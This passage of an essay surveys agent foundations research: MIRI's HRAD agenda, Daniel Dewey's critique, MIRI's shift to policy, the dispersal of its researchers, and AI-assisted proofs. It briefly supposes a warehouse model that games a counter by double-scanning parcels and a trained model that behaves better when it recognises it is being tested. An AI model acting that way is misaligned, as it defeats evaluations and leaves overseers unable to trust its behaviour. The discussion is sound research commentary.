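If the research is a route to a design, she tries to build a new system instead of working on the trained model. The new system's goal is a separate part that people can read, such as "each parcel is at the address on its label". The goal has to refer to things in the system's own model of the world, so she might start with a toy warehouse and a simple planner. She would then try to prove that the goal keeps its meaning when the planner learns something new, such as that staff sometimes split a parcel into two boxes. This is a small version of the problem of the diamond-making machine.

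If the research is meant to clarify concepts, she asks what it would mean for the model to have a goal. Existing definitions give different answers for this machine. Once training stops, it generally isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it no longer adapts. But its score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* could still be high if it scans parcels twice all day to raise the counter. The company needs to know how the model will behave in circumstances that training never produced, so she would look for a definition that bears on this.

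She may also find the question less clear than it looked. MIRI's *2018 Update* gives a related puzzle. Deep Blue reasons only about a chessboard, which is one reason nobody fears it will take over the world. Hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world, even if they thought spirits filled the forest. It is hard to say why their picture counts as a representation of reality and the chessboard doesn't. It is similarly hard to decide whether the warehouse model has goals about parcels or only about database entries.

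If the research is meant to describe existing agents, a researcher studies a trained model. She could put it in a simulated warehouse where scanning a parcel twice raises the counter twice. If it starts scanning everything twice, she changes the simulation so that second scans don't count, and checks whether it learns to stop. Then she looks inside the network for activity that predicts these choices, and alters that activity to see whether the choices change. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the related question of whether researchers could reconstruct a model's internal objectives from saved copies of the network, its gradients and its training data, and how little they would need to record during training to do so.

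| | Build from a theory | Clarify concepts for other builders | Find goals in existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What success delivers | A system, with reasons to expect it to pursue its stated goal | Definitions and theorems that developers can use to judge their own designs | Tests of what a given model is pursuing, and perhaps ways to change it |
| What counts as progress | A part that works, and an explanation of why | Someone can state a question that nobody could state before | A correct prediction about a model in a new situation |
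| How error shows | A part fails or a proof breaks | A definition gives an absurd answer in some case | The model does what the test ruled out |
| Time needed | Enough to finish before someone builds a dangerous system another way | Unknown, since one confusion may hide the next | Little for a first result, but new kinds of model may need new tests |
| Typical failure | The system comes too late or is too weak to compete | Developers never use the concepts | The tests work on today's models and miss a goal in tomorrow's |

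Conceptual progress will be the hardest kind for outsiders to judge. MIRI admitted that people had to recognise its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Its example was logical induction, which excited Soares because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, not because of any particular theorem or algorithm. He also expected this work to be serial, because people can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. A larger staff might therefore not finish much sooner.

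### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's HRAD research. He took it to be a search for complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making, which people might eventually combine into something like an improved AIXI. He tentatively put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%. He put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if little other alignment research were done, and at about 10% after accounting for the rest of the field.

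Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a real AI system, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a source of inspiration. He also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers strongly advocated it. But he knew that such evidence can mislead, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a very significant step forward for philosophy.

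Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially what he called "learning to reason from humans". Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could then do serious harm only through a series of steps that people endorse. Dewey borrowed Christiano's argument that the system needn't understand people perfectly. A rough idea of what people want is enough to know that they would rather not be killed, and a system that asks when unsure can improve from there.

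Soares replied that Dewey had summarised the case for HRAD fairly well. He compared early design mistakes to the decision in the C programming language to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. That decision seemed minor in the early 1970s, but it still causes security holes. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents. He didn't expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its developers would see it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

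Dewey was right about which approach developers would take. Fine-tuning on human preferences is how most companies try to make a language model safe, according to UK AISI, and nobody has built a leading system from HRAD's theories. The approach may still not be good enough, because people can't reliably judge work that is beyond their own ability. UK AISI considers it an open question when the proposed remedies work and whether an adversary could exploit the remaining errors. Developers also reward current models for completing tasks, and Dewey's argument about steps that people endorse doesn't cover what the models learn from those rewards.

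UK AISI has since taken up some of HRAD's questions in a more practical form. It wants guarantees for learning agents that could run on the largest existing computers, so that proofs about alignment apply to real systems and not just to ideals such as Solomonoff induction. It is looking for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent work out the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI also asked for a prior that a limited reasoner could approximate, but it didn't require one that anybody could use.

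### How MIRI ran out of time

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme alongside agent foundations, a search for new, transparent foundations for optimisation, which Soares announced in 2018. It was the closest MIRI came to building something. One attraction was that good engineers could speed it up. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to make faster progress was to hire what it called a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Soares predicted in the announcement that the research would not end soon.

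Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they were moving too slowly to finish before someone built a dangerous AI by other means. Soares was unsure whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. A weakness of learning by building is that a small team whose only attempt fails knows that something is wrong but may never find out what.

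MIRI continued to support agent foundations, which the failure did not discredit. It listed infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* among its most interesting public results of 2020. Cartesian frames are a mathematical framework in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how someone divides up the situation.

The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI made policy and communication its priorities, with the aim of securing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. He still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked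 worse. A colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards.

The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. *MIRI updates*, the newsletter that announced this, attributed it to Soares and Yudkowsky's increasing pessimism about the work yielding significant results soon enough. A reader objected that the point of a halt is to use the extra time, so MIRI ought to fund research on the problems that people would then need to solve. Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI's leaders hadn't had enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

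The objection has some force, because lack of time weakens the case for some of the three strategies more than others. A design is little use if it arrives after someone has built a dangerous system. A clearer concept of a goal would still help a developer halfway through a project, and it would be more useful if governments agreed to stop. The newsletter's reason counts most against the hope of building an agent from a theory, which mattmacdermott already saw fading in 2023.

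### Is it harder to describe every agent than to build one?

One argument suggests that description, which someone might turn to after giving up on building, is the more ambitious aim. In Rice and Manheim's terms, building requires the condition $P$ (that people can understand and predict a system) to hold for one system, while prediction requires it to hold for all. If $P$ holds for all systems, it holds for any particular one, so prediction must be at least as hard as building.

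In the comments on his post, mattmacdermott replied that the two aims seem to need different kinds of understanding, especially if the goal is to build an ideal agent. For example, writing a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays, and someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules.

Shannon's method for perfect chess fits on a page if running time doesn't matter, but knowing it doesn't reveal that a particular program gives up its knights too easily. Conversely, a spectator who has watched a thousand of that program's games may know this but have no idea how to write a better program. So the argument from "one" and "all" is valid for a single condition $P$, but a builder and a describer need to meet different conditions. The builder's system must also be capable and have the right goal, which $P$ does not require.

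The word "all" is misleading too, because no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever make an illegal move. A program can do any calculation before moving. Descriptive researchers don't need a method that general. Wentworth, whom Rice and Manheim quote, compares the kind of prediction he wants to statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics adds nothing logically to the quantum mechanics of the particles in a gas, but in practice people can predict very little of interest about the gas without it.

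A company about to release a model needs an answer about that particular model, which the researcher who has to understand it didn't choose. When nobody knew what kind of machine would be dangerous, a theory had to cover nearly every kind to be sure of covering the right one. By 2026 the leading systems are large neural networks that developers train in broadly similar ways, so a theory of those networks would be a good start.

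Unlike a chess program, a trained model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Observing its behaviour is therefore not enough to describe it accurately, which is why the researcher in the warehouse also looked inside the network. It is unclear how exact her results could be. mattmacdermott left open whether theories of agency would be as accurate as those of physics or only a rough guide, like those of economics. A rough guide could help her choose which tests to run, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

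### Where the researchers went

Agent foundations no longer has a main employer. A month after his job ended, Demski set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly (Demski 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). He had applied for grants but hadn't secured any yet. A reader of MIRI's newsletter who was helping the former team find a legal and financial home thought they might do better in an organisation that believed in their work, but said the team had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda.

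By 2026 the field was a loose network of small groups and independent researchers. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third of its kind, planned for about 35 people. Carnegie Mellon also has a laboratory, led by Vincent Conitzer, that studies the decision theory and game theory of cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to establish it, covering 2021 to 2025. Other researchers work in Altair's group Dovetail or join training programmes such as MATS, where Vazquez Nuñez worked on logical induction. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem about world-models at Google DeepMind, so large companies also do some closely related work.

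Much of the money comes from the same few sources that support AI safety in general. *AI safety funder bulletin* ranks the former Open Philanthropy as by far the largest, with Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) among the smaller ones. The LTFF paid for Rice and Manheim's study of the arguments for HRAD. UK AISI's Alignment Project also provides public money, and its agenda is broad enough to include both Kosoy's computable priors and the search for objectives inside trained networks.

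Neighbouring subjects have more funding. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* (2026) estimates it at $105 million to $145 million for a handful of organisations that work on formal specifications, verification and related tools, a figure that came from an AI model. A single British programme accounts for $79 million of that. The author thinks the shortage is of talent and of institutions able to use the money. Demski's search for funding suggests that some kinds of theory are short of money.

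### When proofs are cheap

MIRI dropped agent foundations because it was slow, but some of the slow work can now be done much faster. By August 2026, language models were refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars, as *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes. This makes one answer to the March 2026 question *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* out of date. It said that AI systems ran simple experiments well and were otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus".

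*Logical Induction* gives an idea of how much time this could save. Garrabrant and colleagues had a list of seventeen desirable properties and needed a criterion that implied as many as possible. If researchers had twenty candidate criteria, they would need to answer 340 questions about whether a given criterion implies a given property. One mathematician spending a week on each would need six and a half years. At $3,000 each, a machine could attempt all of them for about $1 million, and most would presumably be easier than a famous open problem. The machine could also look for proofs that certain properties conflict, like Sawin and Demski's theorem, before anyone spent years trying to combine them.

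Someone still has to think of the criterion. Replying to *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, one commenter argued that the main obstacle is turning scientific and philosophical problems into mathematical ones, which nobody knows how to do systematically. The commenter knew of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with the dangers of advanced AI. Another commenter suspected that a machine could be superhuman at proving things without being good at inventing concepts, and that people might be slow to notice the difference.

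The post's author largely agreed, but answered that easier proofs also help people choose definitions, because they can see the consequences of a bad one sooner. This seems right where a field already has candidate definitions to test. The author's examples are decomposing a neural network into circuits, which is fairly close to having a usable mathematical statement, and whether different minds would converge on the same morality, which is a long way from having one. The question of whether a model has a goal is probably somewhere in between. Several definitions exist, and a machine could quickly find cases where they conflict. But it can prove theorems about a useless definition as easily as about a good one, so people would still need some other reason to prefer one, such as how well it predicts what models do.

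Researchers who want clearer concepts gain much less from a proof that no human understands than builders do, because a builder can use a correct proof without understanding it, at least for a while. Collas argues that the product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were only ever a byproduct. MIRI had said something similar about logical induction, which made its authors less confused partly through writing the paper. They might have understood less if a machine had given them the finished proof.

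One reader of the 2024 newsletter at first opposed MIRI's decision because they thought this kind of research might turn out to be critical and wanted it ready for a period when AI could speed it up. That period seems to have begun, and the people best prepared for it no longer work in one place.

### Could the theory make AI more capable?

Wei Dai has argued several times that HRAD might do harm by advancing AI in general, and Rice and Manheim report that he gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. MIRI took the risk seriously enough to check that logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it. From 2018 it kept most new results private by default, and it expected this to make it harder to recruit, raise funds and get useful criticism.

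MIRI explained the uncertainty with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound for every result, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment theory is like that, everyone should have it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If alignment theory is more like that, publishing it could speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared. Nobody could tell in advance which comparison was better.

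Descriptive theory probably carries more of this risk than a better definition of ideal reasoning does, because it is about systems that companies already sell. The experiment that shows whether the warehouse model is optimizing for its counter also shows the company how to train a more productive one. A commenter on *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* suggested that a full mathematical account of how networks learn might lead to better training methods, and that techniques for steering a model could help developers add abilities it lacks.

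Another reply in the same discussion gave a reason to think that theory still helps safety more than capabilities. Developers can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, but safety needs something that works every time. Deep learning's record gives this some support, since theory has contributed little to its progress over the past twenty years. But the commenter who cited that record doubted that theory would help safety either.

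MIRI also thought the danger would matter less if advanced AI was close, because slow theoretical work would have little time to influence the rest of the field. Machines that prove theorems and write code weaken that argument, because they help everyone who reads the paper turn its ideas into a working system faster.
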